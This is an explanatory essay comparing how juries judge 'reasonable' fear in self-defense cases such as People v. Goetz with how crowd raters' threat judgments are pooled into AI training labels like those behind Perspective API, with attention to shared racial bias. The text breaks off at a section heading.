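# Pooling human judgments of threat: objective standard or shared stereotype

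## Reasonable fear in law and threat labels in AI

Pooling judgments of threat means combining many people's opinions about whether someone or something is dangerous into one verdict. Jurors do this when they decide together whether a frightened person's belief in danger was reasonable. AI developers do it when they ask several people to rate a message, photograph or video clip, then train a model on the combined answer. The pooled verdict carries more authority than one opinion would, and for a decent reason. Any one person may be jumpy, careless or marked by a bad experience, and a group tends to even out these differences. But a group can also agree on a mistake. Self-defense law is a good place to start because New York's legislature and courts have been working out since at least 1829 how much a person's own fear should count.

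### Wrong about the danger, and still justified

Self-defense is a legal justification, so a person who intentionally uses force commits no crime if the defense succeeds. Under section 35.15 of New York's Penal Law, a person may use physical force when he "reasonably believes" that he needs it to defend himself or someone else against what he reasonably believes to be unlawful force, either under way or imminent. To use deadly force, he must reasonably believe both that the other person is using or about to use deadly force, or is committing one of a few serious felonies such as robbery, and that only deadly force will stop it.

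Wachtler (1986), writing for New York's highest court in *People v Goetz*, explained that the state's statutes on deadly force have never required a defendant's belief that he was in danger to be correct. Someone who shoots an attacker holding a convincing toy gun may have a complete defense. He must have really held the belief, and it must be one that a reasonable person, the imagined figure against whom courts measure a defendant, could have held in his circumstances. "Mere fear or fancy", in the words of an older ruling that Wachtler quoted, is not enough.

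The prosecution has to disprove self-defense beyond a reasonable doubt, and this burden can decide a case. In August 2026 Manhattan prosecutors asked a judge to drop an assault charge against a man who had punched a stranger once on a subway platform; the stranger died shortly afterwards. According to Max (2026), in *Case dismissed against NJ man accused of fatally punching stranger*, prosecutors said that the dead man had pushed the defendant, blocked his way and raised his hands as if to fight, and that they could not prove the punch unjustified. The defense lawyer said the defendant had defended himself "like anyone else would". This appeals to what people in general do, but lawyers have long disputed whether "reasonable" refers to what people do or what they ought to do.

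A purely subjective test would require only that the defendant honestly believed he was in danger, while an objective test also requires that a reasonable person would have believed it. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, offers a compromise. Under the Code, an honest belief defeats a murder charge, but if the defendant was reckless or negligent in forming it, a jury can still convict him of a lesser homicide that requires only recklessness or negligence. New York borrowed much of the Code's wording in 1965 but put "reasonably" in front of "believes", which left defendants with either a complete defense or none.

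### *People v. Goetz*

The state's highest court considered the meaning of that adverb in a case about a subway shooting. Wachtler's account follows the evidence before the grand jury, and the court was careful not to present it as settled fact. On December 22, 1984, Bernhard Goetz, a white man of 37, boarded a Manhattan subway car in which four Black teenagers were riding: Troy Canty, Darrell Cabey, James Ramseur and Barry Allen. Canty, possibly with Allen beside him, walked up to Goetz and said "give me five dollars". None of the teenagers showed a weapon, though two had screwdrivers inside their coats, which they said were for breaking into the coin boxes of video machines. Goetz stood up, drew an unlicensed pistol and fired four shots, wounding three of the teenagers. He looked around and fired a fifth at Cabey, severing his spinal cord. Goetz later told police he was certain that none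 of them had a gun, but he had been injured in a mugging a few years before and was afraid of being "maimed".

A grand juror asked what "reasonably believes" meant, and the prosecutor told the jurors to consider whether Goetz had behaved as a reasonable man in his situation. Two lower courts thought this answer was a serious enough error to dismiss the main charges. In the intermediate appeals court's opinion, also titled *People v. Goetz*, the judges objected that the reasonable man is a fiction, and that measuring a defendant against him applies the standards of civil negligence to a question about one man's moral guilt. The objection has some force, because criminal punishment usually depends on what was in the defendant's mind, and a person in honest terror has not chosen to do wrong in the way a robber has.

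Wachtler's court nonetheless reversed them and reinstated the charges. If a belief need only seem reasonable to the person who holds it, "reasonably" adds almost nothing to "believes", citizens set their own standards for when they may shoot, and a defendant acting on a delusion would go free. But jurors must still place the reasonable person in the defendant's circumstances rather than imagine an average man. Those circumstances include what the defendant knew about the people facing him, the physical attributes of everyone present, and any past experience that could give his belief a reasonable basis. In a later New York case, *People v. Wesley*, the judges found a trial court's instruction inadequate because it did not fully convey that jurors must consider the defendant's circumstances.

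Goldstein, in *Race, Reasonableness, and the Rule of Law* (2003), points out how broad the phrase "physical attributes" is. The passage never mentions race and does not stop a juror from treating a victim's race as a reason for fear. An objective test can therefore reject a defendant's private standard and still allow a prejudice he shares with the jury.

Famous Trials' *Bernhard Goetz*, which draws on books by one of the jurors and by the law professor George Fletcher, describes the jury's deliberations in the 1987 trial. Three jurors at first held out against acquittal on the assault charges. One of them argued that the teenagers had probably meant only to intimidate Goetz into handing over money, and that he had used far more force than this called for. Another juror then cut out figures and moved them across a diagram of the subway car, so that "Unreasonable Number One" and two companions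 closed in on a comical "William Reasonable". The holdouts were persuaded that anyone would have been afraid in that car. The jury acquitted Goetz of attempted murder, assault and reckless endangerment, and convicted him only of carrying a loaded, unlicensed gun.

Even if anyone would have been afraid, it does not follow that a reasonable person would have thought deadly force necessary. The University of Virginia School of Law's *Dengrove Collection Writeup* describes the difference between intimidation and threat as one of the key questions of the trial. The burden of proof also mattered a good deal, and the twelve jurors reminded one another that Goetz had nothing to prove. Their verdict means that the prosecution failed to rule out a reasonable fear, which is a weaker finding than that the fear was reasonable.

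Nine years later, a second jury considered the shooting of Cabey and reached the opposite conclusion. The Associated Press' *Jury hands down $43M verdict in lawsuit against Goetz* (1996) reported that a Bronx jury of four Black and two Hispanic members found unanimously that Goetz had acted recklessly and without justification. The criminal jury had been mostly white, but too much else had changed to attribute the whole difference to the juries' racial makeup. A civil plaintiff needs only to show that a claim is more likely true than not, Goetz testified this time, and crime in the city had fallen. Cabey's lawyers also argued openly that Goetz was a racist, whereas Goldstein notes that nobody had argued the issue of race directly at the criminal trial. Still, the two juries reached opposite unanimous judgments about the same man's use of force, so a group's unanimity is much weaker evidence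 about the danger than about agreement within the group.

### From a verdict to a label

An AI threat label comes from a shorter process. A developer gathers examples, such as messages that may contain threats or clips from a security camera, and pays or asks several people, called raters, to judge each one. Each rater gives a threat judgment, an assessment of whether the person or thing in the example is dangerous or how dangerous it is, usually by picking from a few options or marking a scale. An aggregation rule, such as majority vote or the mean, combines these judgments into a single threat label. The developer then trains a model to reproduce such labels on new examples, or scores the model by how often it does.

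Annotators who label threats for an AI system resemble a jury. In both cases, several ordinary people judge a danger, a rule combines their views, and others then treat the result as a standard rather than somebody's opinion. Much also depends on how the people interpret words like "reasonable" or "threatening", and Goldstein complains that the Goetz jurors had no legal guidance on this.

The differences are large, though, and most of them are reasons to trust a label less than a verdict. A jury decides about one past act after days or weeks of evidence, with lawyers on both sides, and its members argue until they agree. Raters often see a few seconds of video or a line of text, and typically work alone. If the Goetz jury was wrong, it was wrong about one defendant, though that error would still have been serious for Cabey. A set of labels affects a model's output in every similar case, possibly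 millions of them, and the people in those cases had no part in the labeling.

A juror judges the person who was afraid and decides whether to excuse his mistake, while a rater judges the person who caused the fear. Criminal law can be somewhat generous toward mistakes because the alternative is to imprison a frightened man on a train who had seconds to decide, whereas a developer has months to build a dataset. A criminal trial also gives the defendant the benefit of the doubt, and Goldstein describes the victim of a supposed act of self-defense as a third and weaker voice, without comparable protections. In a dataset, nobody gets the benefit of the doubt unless the developer writes it into the aggregation rule. A standard lenient enough to acquit someone who misjudged a stranger may therefore be a poor one for deciding which strangers a machine should flag.

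### What "objective" can mean

People call both the reasonable-person test and a label from many raters "objective", and the word can mean at least three things. One is that the verdict does not depend on any one person's view. Wachtler's court insisted on this when it refused to let Goetz alone decide whether his fear was reasonable. Another is that the verdict is correct about the facts, such as whether the teenagers were about to rob Goetz. A third is that someone could justify the verdict to the people it affects, including Cabey, with reasons they would have no good ground to reject.

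Either claim can easily be true without the other. Someone who shoots at a person holding a convincing toy gun is wrong about the facts, yet may be able to justify the mistake even to the other side. A verdict can also be right by luck, on grounds that nobody could defend to the person it concerns.

Pooling almost automatically makes threat judgments independent of any one person's view, since a single rater among a thousand can barely move an average. Checking whether the pooled judgments are also correct requires comparing them with what later happened or with the facts at the time. Justifying them requires reasons, which a count of votes does not contain.

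### The stranger and the pocket

Suppose a thousand raters each watch a clip of a man walking toward the camera at night. The clip ends as he reaches into his jacket pocket, and each rater scores how threatening he is from 0 to 100. Half the raters see a Black man and half see a white man, but the clips are otherwise identical. In both cases the man then takes out a phone, which the raters don't see.

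Some raters will make idiosyncratic errors, meaning errors peculiar to one judge. One was robbed last month and rates the man far too high, another grew up on a quiet street and rates him too low, and a third was looking at the wrong part of the screen. Because some of these errors are too high and others too low, they tend to cancel out when many judgments are averaged, so a developer can improve the labels by hiring more raters.

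Now suppose that most of the raters, whatever else they differ on, add ten points when the man is Black. This is shared bias, error in the same direction across most of a population. Adding more raters doesn't remove it from the average, because most of them add the same ten points. Worse, averaging hides the raters' disagreement, so the label looks more trustworthy than any single judgment even though it still contains the bias.

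*Negrophobia and Reasonable Racism* (Armour, 1997) opens with a similar scene. On a rainy night, a woman at a bank machine sees a young Black man enter the lobby and reach inside his coat. She shoots him, then learns that he was reaching for a billfold. Armour considers three arguments she could make that it was reasonable to use his race: that most people would have done so, that crime statistics supported it, and that an earlier assault by a Black attacker had left her with this fear. Armour rejects all three, but they fail in different ways when many judgments are pooled. Averaging dilutes the fear left by one assault. The appeal to what most people would do becomes a stronger courtroom defense as more people share the belief behind it, but if that belief is mistaken, the average also reproduces the mistake more faithfully.

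The appeal to statistics is harder to classify because anyone who makes it denies that the ten extra points are an error. Checking outcomes could show whether those points reflect a real difference in danger, but it could not show why a man reaching for his phone should be judged by what other people have done.

Whether a given pool of raters shares a bias has to be tested. In *Racialized Self-Defense* (2022), Park gave online crowd workers the facts of the Goetz case, with photographs showing the victims as either Black or white, and analyzed the answers of 242 of them. They rated from 0 to 100 how far the defendant could reasonably believe that he faced a physical threat. The mean was about 77, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Park also used three versions of the defense lawyer's statement, and in each version the average ratings for Black and white victims were within four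 points of each other. These results show no clear sign of a large shared bias. However, the facts of the case include a demand for money, which makes the threat less ambiguous than a hand in a pocket would.

Behind the averages, however, participants who saw Black victims tended to find the fear more reasonable if they scored higher on a scale of racial resentment (a correlation of 0.33). The correlation with a preference for social hierarchy was just as strong, so racial attitudes may not be the whole explanation. When some raters share a leaning like this, averaging doesn't cancel it as it would one rater's individual errors, and how much it affects the average depends on who is in the pool. About three quarters of Park's participants were white.

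## Whether "reasonable" means typical or justified

Calling a fear reasonable can mean that most people in that position would have been afraid, or that they ought to have been. More generally, under a typical standard, a belief is reasonable if most people, or the average person, would hold it, while under a justified standard, it is reasonable if people ought to hold it, whatever most of them believe.

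If "reasonable" means typical, pooling people's judgments in a well-run survey comes close to settling which fears are reasonable. A prejudice that nearly everyone shares is then not an error, because the standard is what nearly everyone thinks. If "reasonable" means justified, the same survey is only evidence, and possibly poor evidence.

### The case for the typical standard

Most legal theorists now reject the typical standard, but there is a decent case for it. It gives people fair notice, because they can see how others behave and adjust, whereas they can't find out in advance what a judge will decide they ought to have believed. The law's traditional wording also supports it. Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, notes that an English court in 1837 compared a defendant with "a man of ordinary prudence", and that most American model jury instructions on negligence, meaning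 a failure to take reasonable care, still combine reasonableness with ordinariness. If jurors hear "ordinary care" but the court means something more demanding, neither they nor the defendant had proper warning.

The typical standard also restrains judges, who are few and not much like the people they judge. If reasonableness depends on what the public believes, judges can't replace the public's outlook with their own. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that jurors should put aside their idiosyncrasies and "represent the feeling of the community". *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) quotes this passage but doubts the usual reading, that Holmes favored the plain average. Tobia thinks Holmes meant the average conduct of prudent people.

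It is also hard to explain why a defendant deserves blame and prison if nine in ten people would have felt the same terror and done the same thing. Criminal law already makes some allowance for this. When a victim's conduct would have made a reasonable person lose self-control, a killing may count as manslaughter rather than murder. As Tobia points out, an ideal person doesn't kill however badly someone provokes him, so this rule would never apply under a purely justified standard. The rule makes sense only because ordinary people sometimes lose control.

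However, the protection extends only to people whose failings are common. The defendant in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) built a haystack near his boundary and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and it burned down his neighbor's cottages. He argued that he had done his best with the poor judgment he had, but he lost. Jaeger compares this case with a 1996 decision in which Wisconsin's supreme court applied the ordinary adult standard to a teenage girl who functioned at the cognitive level of a preschooler. So a defendant escapes blame for a common weakness but is held liable for an unusual one, even if he could do nothing about it. This is odd for a rule that owes much of its appeal to assigning blame fairly.

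### *The T.J. Hooper* and the man on the omnibus

The best-known authority against treating "reasonable" as typical is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Cargo owners sued over goods lost in a storm, arguing that the tug should have carried a reliable radio that could receive weather warnings. The defense replied that tug operators did not commonly install such radios. Judge Learned Hand rejected common practice as the test, writing that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

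Hand still thought common practice was relevant. He added that reasonable prudence is in most cases the same as common prudence, but that common prudence is never strictly its measure, because a whole trade may have been slow to adopt something useful. What others do can therefore be strong evidence of what is reasonable, but it doesn't determine what is reasonable, since everyone can be wrong at once.

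The United Kingdom's Supreme Court went further in *Healthcare at Home v. Common Services Agency* (2014), a dispute over bidding for a Scottish health-service contract. English lawyers traditionally call the reasonable person "the man on the Clapham omnibus", after a London bus route. Lord Reed said it would be misconceived to call actual passengers to testify about what they would have done or foreseen. Even if a party could prove that its witnesses were reasonable men, their evidence would be "beside the point", because the court applies a legal standard rather than deriving one from people's habits.

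In an earlier American case, *Yarborough v. Alvarado* (2004), police had questioned a 17-year-old. Justice Breyer's dissent made fun of the idea that the reasonable person is the statistical average. He wrote that nobody expects a court to pretend that the boy was the average person, "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree".

None of these three cases is about self-defense. Carrying a radio takes foresight and money, while a frightened person may have two seconds to act. But Hand's reasoning isn't specific to radios. If an entire trade can be careless, an entire public can be too ready to see danger, and it would be strange to hold the trade liable for its mistake but accept the public's mistake as a defense. The economist Alan Miller and the law professor Ronen Perry go further and call a purely empirical definition of reasonableness "logically unacceptable".

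The justified standard is difficult to specify because it needs an account of what makes an act justified. Tobia lists many candidates, including maximizing welfare, the community's values, what a virtuous person would do, and respect for everyone's equal freedom. These can lead to different conclusions about the same act, so a judge has to choose among them, which brings back the worry about judges imposing their own outlook. Requiring judges to give reasons does not by itself free them from bias, and a bench of judges is also a small pool of people.

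Jaeger considers a compromise that bases the standard on real behavior but sets it above what is typical. An "aspirational" reasonable person acts as the most careful and capable members of the community would, perhaps at the ninetieth percentile. If a quarter of pedestrians would have noticed a banana peel on a crowded sidewalk, someone who slipped on it was reasonable by the typical standard, since most people would have slipped too, but negligent by the aspirational one.

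A ninetieth-percentile standard of care works tolerably well for banana peels, where more care is plainly better, but it is harder to apply to fear. The most careful tenth of the public might be the people quickest to protect themselves from a stranger, or the people slowest to think ill of him. The ninetieth percentile could lie at either end of the scale until someone decides which kind of care to reward.

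### The reasonable racist and the intelligent Bayesian

Armour's woman at the bank machine, who shot a young Black man as he reached for his billfold, can defend herself by appealing to what most people believe. Armour calls a defendant who argues this way the "reasonable racist". The argument has three steps:

1. If most people in the defendant's position would hold a belief, the belief is reasonable.
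2. Most people in her position would have believed that this man was about to attack her, partly because he was Black.
3. Therefore her belief was reasonable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Armour grants the second for the sake of argument and attacks the first. How common a belief is matters legally only if the law defines reasonable beliefs as common ones, and courts have no good reason to accept that definition. Armour writes, in a line Tobia quotes, that the role of the courts under this definition is "to observe rather than define the attributes of the reasonable man", so they would have to treat any common prejudice as reasonable. Reasonableness also depends on the interests of everyone involved, including the interest of the man with the billfold in not being killed because of other people's opinions about him.

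Armour's answer to the reasonable racist does not depend on survey results. One could instead attack the second premise by pointing out that Park's participants gave similar average ratings to the Goetz shooting whether the victims were Black or white, but that answer would fail if a better survey supported her premise.

The woman has a second argument, which Armour attributes to an "intelligent Bayesian", after Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. She says that young Black men commit robbery at a higher rate than other people, so race was one legitimate clue among several. This argument depends on whether her figures are right and bear on the situation, not on how many people agree with her. *The T.J. Hooper* therefore doesn't rebut it, because it doesn't rely on common practice.

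Her argument needs different replies. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 10,000 men of one group who enter a bank lobby at night intends a robbery, and 3 in 10,000 men of another. She is right that a man from the second group is three times as likely to be a robber. But 9,997 in 10,000 men from that group intend no robbery, and a threefold difference between two tiny risks can do little to justify a decision to shoot. Nearly all the justification has to come from the hand inside the coat, and nearly as much would have to come from it if the man were white.

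Armour also argues that people who already hold a stereotype tend to give such statistics too much weight, and that whether it is reasonable to act on a probability depends on who suffers when the guess is wrong. Here innocent Black men suffer each time someone reasons as she does. A poll of how threatening people find Black strangers would supply the evidence the reasonable racist needs, but it would not answer these objections.

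### How ordinary people use the word

Jurors usually have to apply "reasonable" without much explanation, so it matters what they take the word to mean. Tobia studied how people understand it in three online experiments. In the first, 48 people gave a reasonable figure for each of 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television in a day, and Tobia compared their answers with other people's estimates of the average and the ideal. The mean reasonable figure fell between the estimated average and ideal for 17 of the 20 quantities, and for 18 when 59 new participants imagined themselves as jurors. A third experiment, with 217 people, used 13 quantities closer to real legal disputes. The reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of them, with or without the legal setting.

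Some of the mean answers from these experiments show how it looks:

| Quantity | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of delay before a criminal trial | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Hours of television in a day | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28 | 32 | 35 |
| Unexpected costs on a $10,000 building job | $2,500 | $1,700 | $1,300 |
| Servings of vegetables in a month | 34 | 46 | 68 |

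Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of what people do and what they should do, and that courts should treat it as one. The evidence that what people do matters is a little weaker than the table suggests. In the third experiment, when participants received no legal setting, the average did not significantly predict the reasonable figure after Tobia corrected for multiple tests, and a model that used only the ideal did almost as well as the hybrid. With the legal setting, both the average and the ideal mattered, though the ideal mattered more.

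These comparisons also use group means, which matters for pooling. If half the participants took "reasonable" to mean typical and answered 17 weeks, and the other half took it to mean ideal and answered 7, the mean would be 12 even though nobody had a hybrid concept in mind. Tobia considers a related possibility, that people average competing ideals, and argues that the data fit it poorly. But two groups, each using one standard, would produce much the same pattern as a population in which everyone blends the two.

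Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, repeated the exercise in ten countries and eight languages, with 2,351 participants and 33 questions. They used medians, which a few extreme answers don't distort. In nine of the countries, the median reasonable answer lay between the average and the ideal, or matched one of them, for at least 85 percent of the questions. In India the figure was 30 percent, no better than chance. Participants there also gave a higher figure for the ideal share of schoolchildren who suffer bullying than for the average share, which may point to a problem with the survey rather than a different idea of reasonableness. Counting ties as successes helps the hybrid theory. When ties don't count, the pattern still holds for more than half the questions in most countries, but for just under half in Lithuania and none in India.

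Italians put the average number of loud events at a football field near a quiet neighborhood at 30 a year, the ideal number at 12 and the reasonable number at 20. Americans answered 12, 6 and 10. Tobia and colleagues warn against reading much into national differences, because they recruited participants differently in each country. Within each sample, though, the reasonable number is close to what those participants think is normal. People who believe that noise is common will accept more of it as reasonable, and people who believe that a certain fear is common could well be more willing to accept that fear as reasonable.

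Jaeger directly tested whether other people's conduct changes a verdict. In the first experiment, 99 participants acted as jurors in four negligence cases, each about a company that had skipped a precaution. Jaeger told them that either 90 percent or 10 percent of others in the company's position would have taken the precaution, and separately whether it would have saved more than it cost. Participants found the company negligent 77 percent of the time when most others would have taken the precaution, and 49 percent of the time when few would have. Costs and benefits made no significant difference, even in a second experiment with 111 people and a much larger gap between cost and benefit.

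Tobia and his coauthors fairly object, on behalf of the economic view, that the jury instruction Jaeger used contains the phrase "ordinary care" and so steers people toward custom. Jaeger's later work, *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, also qualifies the result. It reports five further experiments with 1,046 participants, who judged conduct more unreasonable when the precaution was worth its cost. They also responded to the probability of harm by itself, more strongly than a pure comparison of costs and benefits would predict. So ordinary people give some weight to costs and benefits, not just to common practice.

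The 2021 experiments also do not show that people regard common practice as the measure of reasonableness. If nine firms in ten buy a safer truck, a juror may sensibly infer that the truck is worth buying. That juror is using custom as evidence, as Hand allowed. A third experiment gives this reading some support. Jaeger varied the share of others who would have taken the precaution from 0 to 90 percent. Under a strict typical standard, negligence verdicts should jump at about half, but they rose fairly steadily. A fourth experiment, about individuals who failed to see, hear or remember something, fits the typical standard better. In it, 18 of 53 participants switched from "not negligent" to "negligent" somewhere above 25 percent, as someone who compares a defendant with the average person would.

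Evidence from everyday language counts against giving typicality such a large role. Lucien Baumgartner and Markus Kneer used machine learning to sort uses of "reasonable" in Reddit comments. According to Tobia and colleagues, who summarize the study, the classifier labeled only 17 percent of the uses as purely descriptive and 53 percent as evaluative, like uses of "wise" or "justified". The other 30 percent were like uses of "rainy", a descriptive word that often implies something good or bad. If people mainly used "reasonable" to report what is common, the descriptive share should be far larger. The result suggests that people who call a fear reasonable are mostly approving of it. It doesn't refute the hybrid account, because their approval may still depend on what they think is normal, just as someone can praise a price as reasonable while relying on what such things usually cost.

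*How to make a reasonable person*, a 2026 study by Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, gave participants eleven fictional cases, including one about a woman who shot her abusive husband as he attacked her, and listed fifteen facts about each defendant. Some participants rated how relevant, controllable and normal each fact was. Others imagined a reasonable person in the defendant's place and said which facts would stay the same or change, keeping 59 percent and changing only 6 percent, nearly all of them actions. The more normal a fact seemed, the more likely they were to keep it. They tended to change facts that seemed abnormal and within the defendant's control.

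People seem, then, to construct the reasonable person by starting with the defendant and changing whatever looks out of place. Wu and colleagues did not test racial fear, but jurors who reason this way will probably leave the defendant's prejudice and fear unchanged, because a prejudice that most jurors share will look normal to them and a sudden fear will look hard to control. The study also supports the suspicion about two camps. When participants rated whether a juror should take a defendant's background or personality into account, many answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, and few were close to the averages of 55 and 52 out of 100.

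### How much of a shared bias a hybrid standard keeps

Tobia argues that a hybrid standard avoids the problem of the reasonable racist because common belief never settles the matter alone. The standard does avoid the worst of the problem, but common belief can still influence the answer, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

Write T for the typical threat rating, J for the justified one, and w for the weight that the hybrid gives to the typical. The reasonable rating is then

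R = wT + (1 − w)J.

If a shared bias adds b points to the typical rating, so that T = J + b, the reasonable rating becomes J + wb, which keeps a fraction w of the bias. In the table above, the reasonable figure is three tenths of the way from the ideal to the average for trial delays and nearly two thirds of the way for vegetables. If people treated fear similarly, which these experiments did not test, the reasonable rating would keep between three and six or seven of the ten extra points that raters gave the Black man reaching into his pocket.

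Even this is optimistic, because it assumes someone knows J. In the experiments, the ideal is an average of what ordinary people consider ideal. If a stereotype also adds c points to how wary they think a person ought to be, the total error is wb + (1 − w)c. Asking people what they should believe instead of what they do believe may well reduce the bias, since many people hold ideals better than their reflexes, but it won't eliminate a prejudice they sincerely endorse.

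Adding a few points can change the result in a close case, because verdicts and decisions to flag someone are all or nothing.

Tobia also distinguishes a steady blend of the typical and the ideal from two other ways of combining them. A "corrected average" begins with common practice and adjusts it where it conflicts with some value, which removes a shared bias only if somebody notices it. A "corrected ideal" begins with what people should do and relaxes that standard where it asks too much of them. For self-defense, the corrected ideal looks like the best of the three, because it can forgive a frightened person for thinking fast without accepting the stereotype that shaped whom he feared. But someone still has to decide which common weaknesses deserve forgiveness, and they can't settle that by looking at common practice.

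In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) asks what would remain of the concept of reasonableness if researchers removed known biases from people's judgments, and again finds an intermediate standard, partly descriptive and partly prescriptive. For some biases, it is easy to say what should be removed. In a study by Susan and Gary LaBine that Tobia and colleagues cite, mock jurors judged therapists who had assessed how dangerous a patient was. When the patient later became violent, 24 percent of the jurors called the therapist negligent, compared with 6 percent when the patient did not. The therapist did not know the outcome when making the assessment, so jurors should ignore it. A shared stereotype is harder to remove. If part of what makes a belief reasonable is that people commonly hold it, then part of the stereotype belongs in the standard, and researchers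 must decide what is justified before they can say how much to remove.

### Blaming someone for a common fear

The criminal-law theorist Stephen Garvey objects that if courts adopt the justified standard and the woman at the bank machine loses her defense, they punish her for what she believes. A second defendant might shoot in the same circumstances, just as honestly certain that she was about to die, but with a certainty that had nothing to do with race. If she goes free and the woman at the bank machine goes to prison, the difference between them seems to be a racist belief, and a liberal state isn't supposed to imprison people for their beliefs, however ugly.

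She goes to prison for killing someone. Many people hold the same belief, and the state leaves them alone unless they act on it. Refusing to accept a belief as an excuse is different from making it a crime. This reply is mostly right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. She believed she was saving her own life, and if that had been true, she would have done nothing wrong. The law can fault her only for how she came to believe it, and people have limited control over that. The Model Penal Code's compromise fits this concern better than New York's all-or-nothing rule.

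The objection is strongest where the defendant doesn't know about the bias. Psychologists use the term implicit bias for associations that can influence a person's judgment without her awareness or approval. Jules Holroyd and Federico Picinali, in *Implicit Bias, Self-Defence, and the Reasonable Person*, argue that this leaves courts with a dilemma. If the reasonable person has no such bias, a defendant who acquired hers through no fault of her own may fail a test she had no fair chance of passing. If the reasonable person has the biases of ordinary people, the courts make racist stereotypes part of the legal standard, and the victims suffer for it. A hybrid standard that falls between these two does some of each kind of harm.

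Developers of AI systems face only half of this dilemma, because they can correct a biased threat label without punishing the raters who produced it or deciding whether those raters were to blame for their bias.

### The juror's own view or the community's

Even if everyone agreed on a standard, jurors would still need to know whose opinion to give. The criminal-law scholar Youngjae Lee has asked whether jurors making a moral judgment should report their own view or the community's. Holmes's remark about the feeling of the community suggests they should report the community's view, while the ordinary picture of a juror searching her conscience suggests they should report their own.

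The same twelve jurors can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether "reasonable" means typical or justified. Suppose every juror thinks a defendant's fear was unjustified but believes that most of the neighborhood would have shared it. They will reject the claim of self-defense if they report their own views, but accept it unanimously if they report what they take to be the community's view. They may all be wrong about the neighbors. Tobia observes that a standard based on common practice could refer either to what people actually do or to what others think they do, and that these may differ. A jury can therefore endorse a stereotype that none of its members holds, because each overestimates how many other people hold it.

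Asking jurors for the community's view has one advantage, because an eccentric or bigoted juror has to set her own opinion aside. But it also lets a juror affirm a prejudice without taking responsibility for it, and it weakens some remedies for bias. Cynthia Lee proposes that jurors imagine the same events with the races reversed. This can make a juror doubt her own judgment, but a juror who is predicting her neighbors' reactions may predict that they would react differently if the races were reversed.

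If "reasonable" means justified, jurors should give their own considered view, because a forecast of public opinion can't show what people ought to believe. If it means typical, they should forecast what most people would believe, though a survey would do this better than twelve people guessing in a closed room. Jurors seldom learn which task they have. Jaeger notes that they typically hear a phrase or two about a reasonably prudent person at the end of a tiring trial, and that the judge may not be free to answer their questions about it. A rater who sees only the word "threatening" above a set of buttons must also choose between giving her own view and predicting other people's, and a developer who counts the clicks can't tell which she did.

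## How raters' answers become a threat label

Since 2017, Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run a free service called Perspective API that scores text for toxicity, roughly the kind of rudeness that drives people out of a conversation. It also scores narrower categories separately, including threats. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. The service is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day.

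Many of the labels will outlast the service because Jigsaw published labels for about 1.8 million comments. The comments come from Civil Comments, a platform that, according to the Perspective API website, shut down in 2017. Suppose one of them, under a local news story about a zoning vote, reads "Somebody should pay that councilman a visit." The writer may want people to lobby the councilman or to hurt him.

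### The raters and the question

Jigsaw showed the comments to crowd raters, people paid to do small online tasks. More than 8,000 raters contributed, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Each rater read a comment and chose "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", then answered questions about subtypes of toxicity, according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). Jigsaw used the rating guidelines it had published for Perspective.

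Perspective defines a threat as text that describes "an intention to inflict pain, injury, or violence against an individual or group", according to QCRI's *Perspective API*, a guide from a computing institute in Qatar. Its score, however, is the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as having a given attribute, such as threat, according to Jigsaw documentation that a user quotes in a GitHub discussion. The writer's intention and the reader's perception can differ for the comment about the councilman, much as Goetz's fear could differ from what the four teenagers meant to do.

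Some datasets record raters' own reactions separately from their judgments about other people's. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, describe a collection of tweets for which raters said whether each tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. When the question is vaguer, concern about pay can also influence raters' answers. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of research on data labeling, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) describe workers who guess what the client wants to hear because the client may refuse to pay them, so their labels partly reflect their beliefs about the client.

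Small changes in the question can change the labels considerably. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (2023) with four sets of examples, each with a rule. One set paired photographs of dogs with a rule against aggressive dogs in an apartment building, and another paired photographs of clothes with a dress code. Some raters never saw the rule and only said whether certain features were present, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. The researchers used these answers to work out whether each example broke the rule. Other raters read the rule and judged directly whether each example broke it.

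Raters who only reported features produced more violation labels than raters who judged the rule directly. The average difference ranged from about 8 percent for the dress code to about 20 percent for the dogs. When the researchers trained a model on the feature answers, it predicted too many violations compared with a model trained on the direct judgments. People seem to hold back when they know they are accusing someone of breaking a rule, even if they would readily describe the same dog as aggressive.

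A threat label can easily confuse whether a comment sounds threatening with whether it deserves removal. Raters who are asked "Does this comment sound threatening?" judge a feature of the comment, but a website may use their answers to delete it or report its author to the police. The experiment did not cover threats, so the gap for them could be larger or smaller than 20 percent. Still, someone who wants to know whether a comment deserves removal should ask raters that question.

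Raters' answers also depend on how much context they see. Perspective receives a short piece of text without the conversation around it. This may make a joke between friends look like a threat, but missing context does not always make raters harsher. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they had the context. Similarly, "a visit" sounds more threatening to someone who knows that the councilman received a brick through his window last week.

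### From a share of votes to a label

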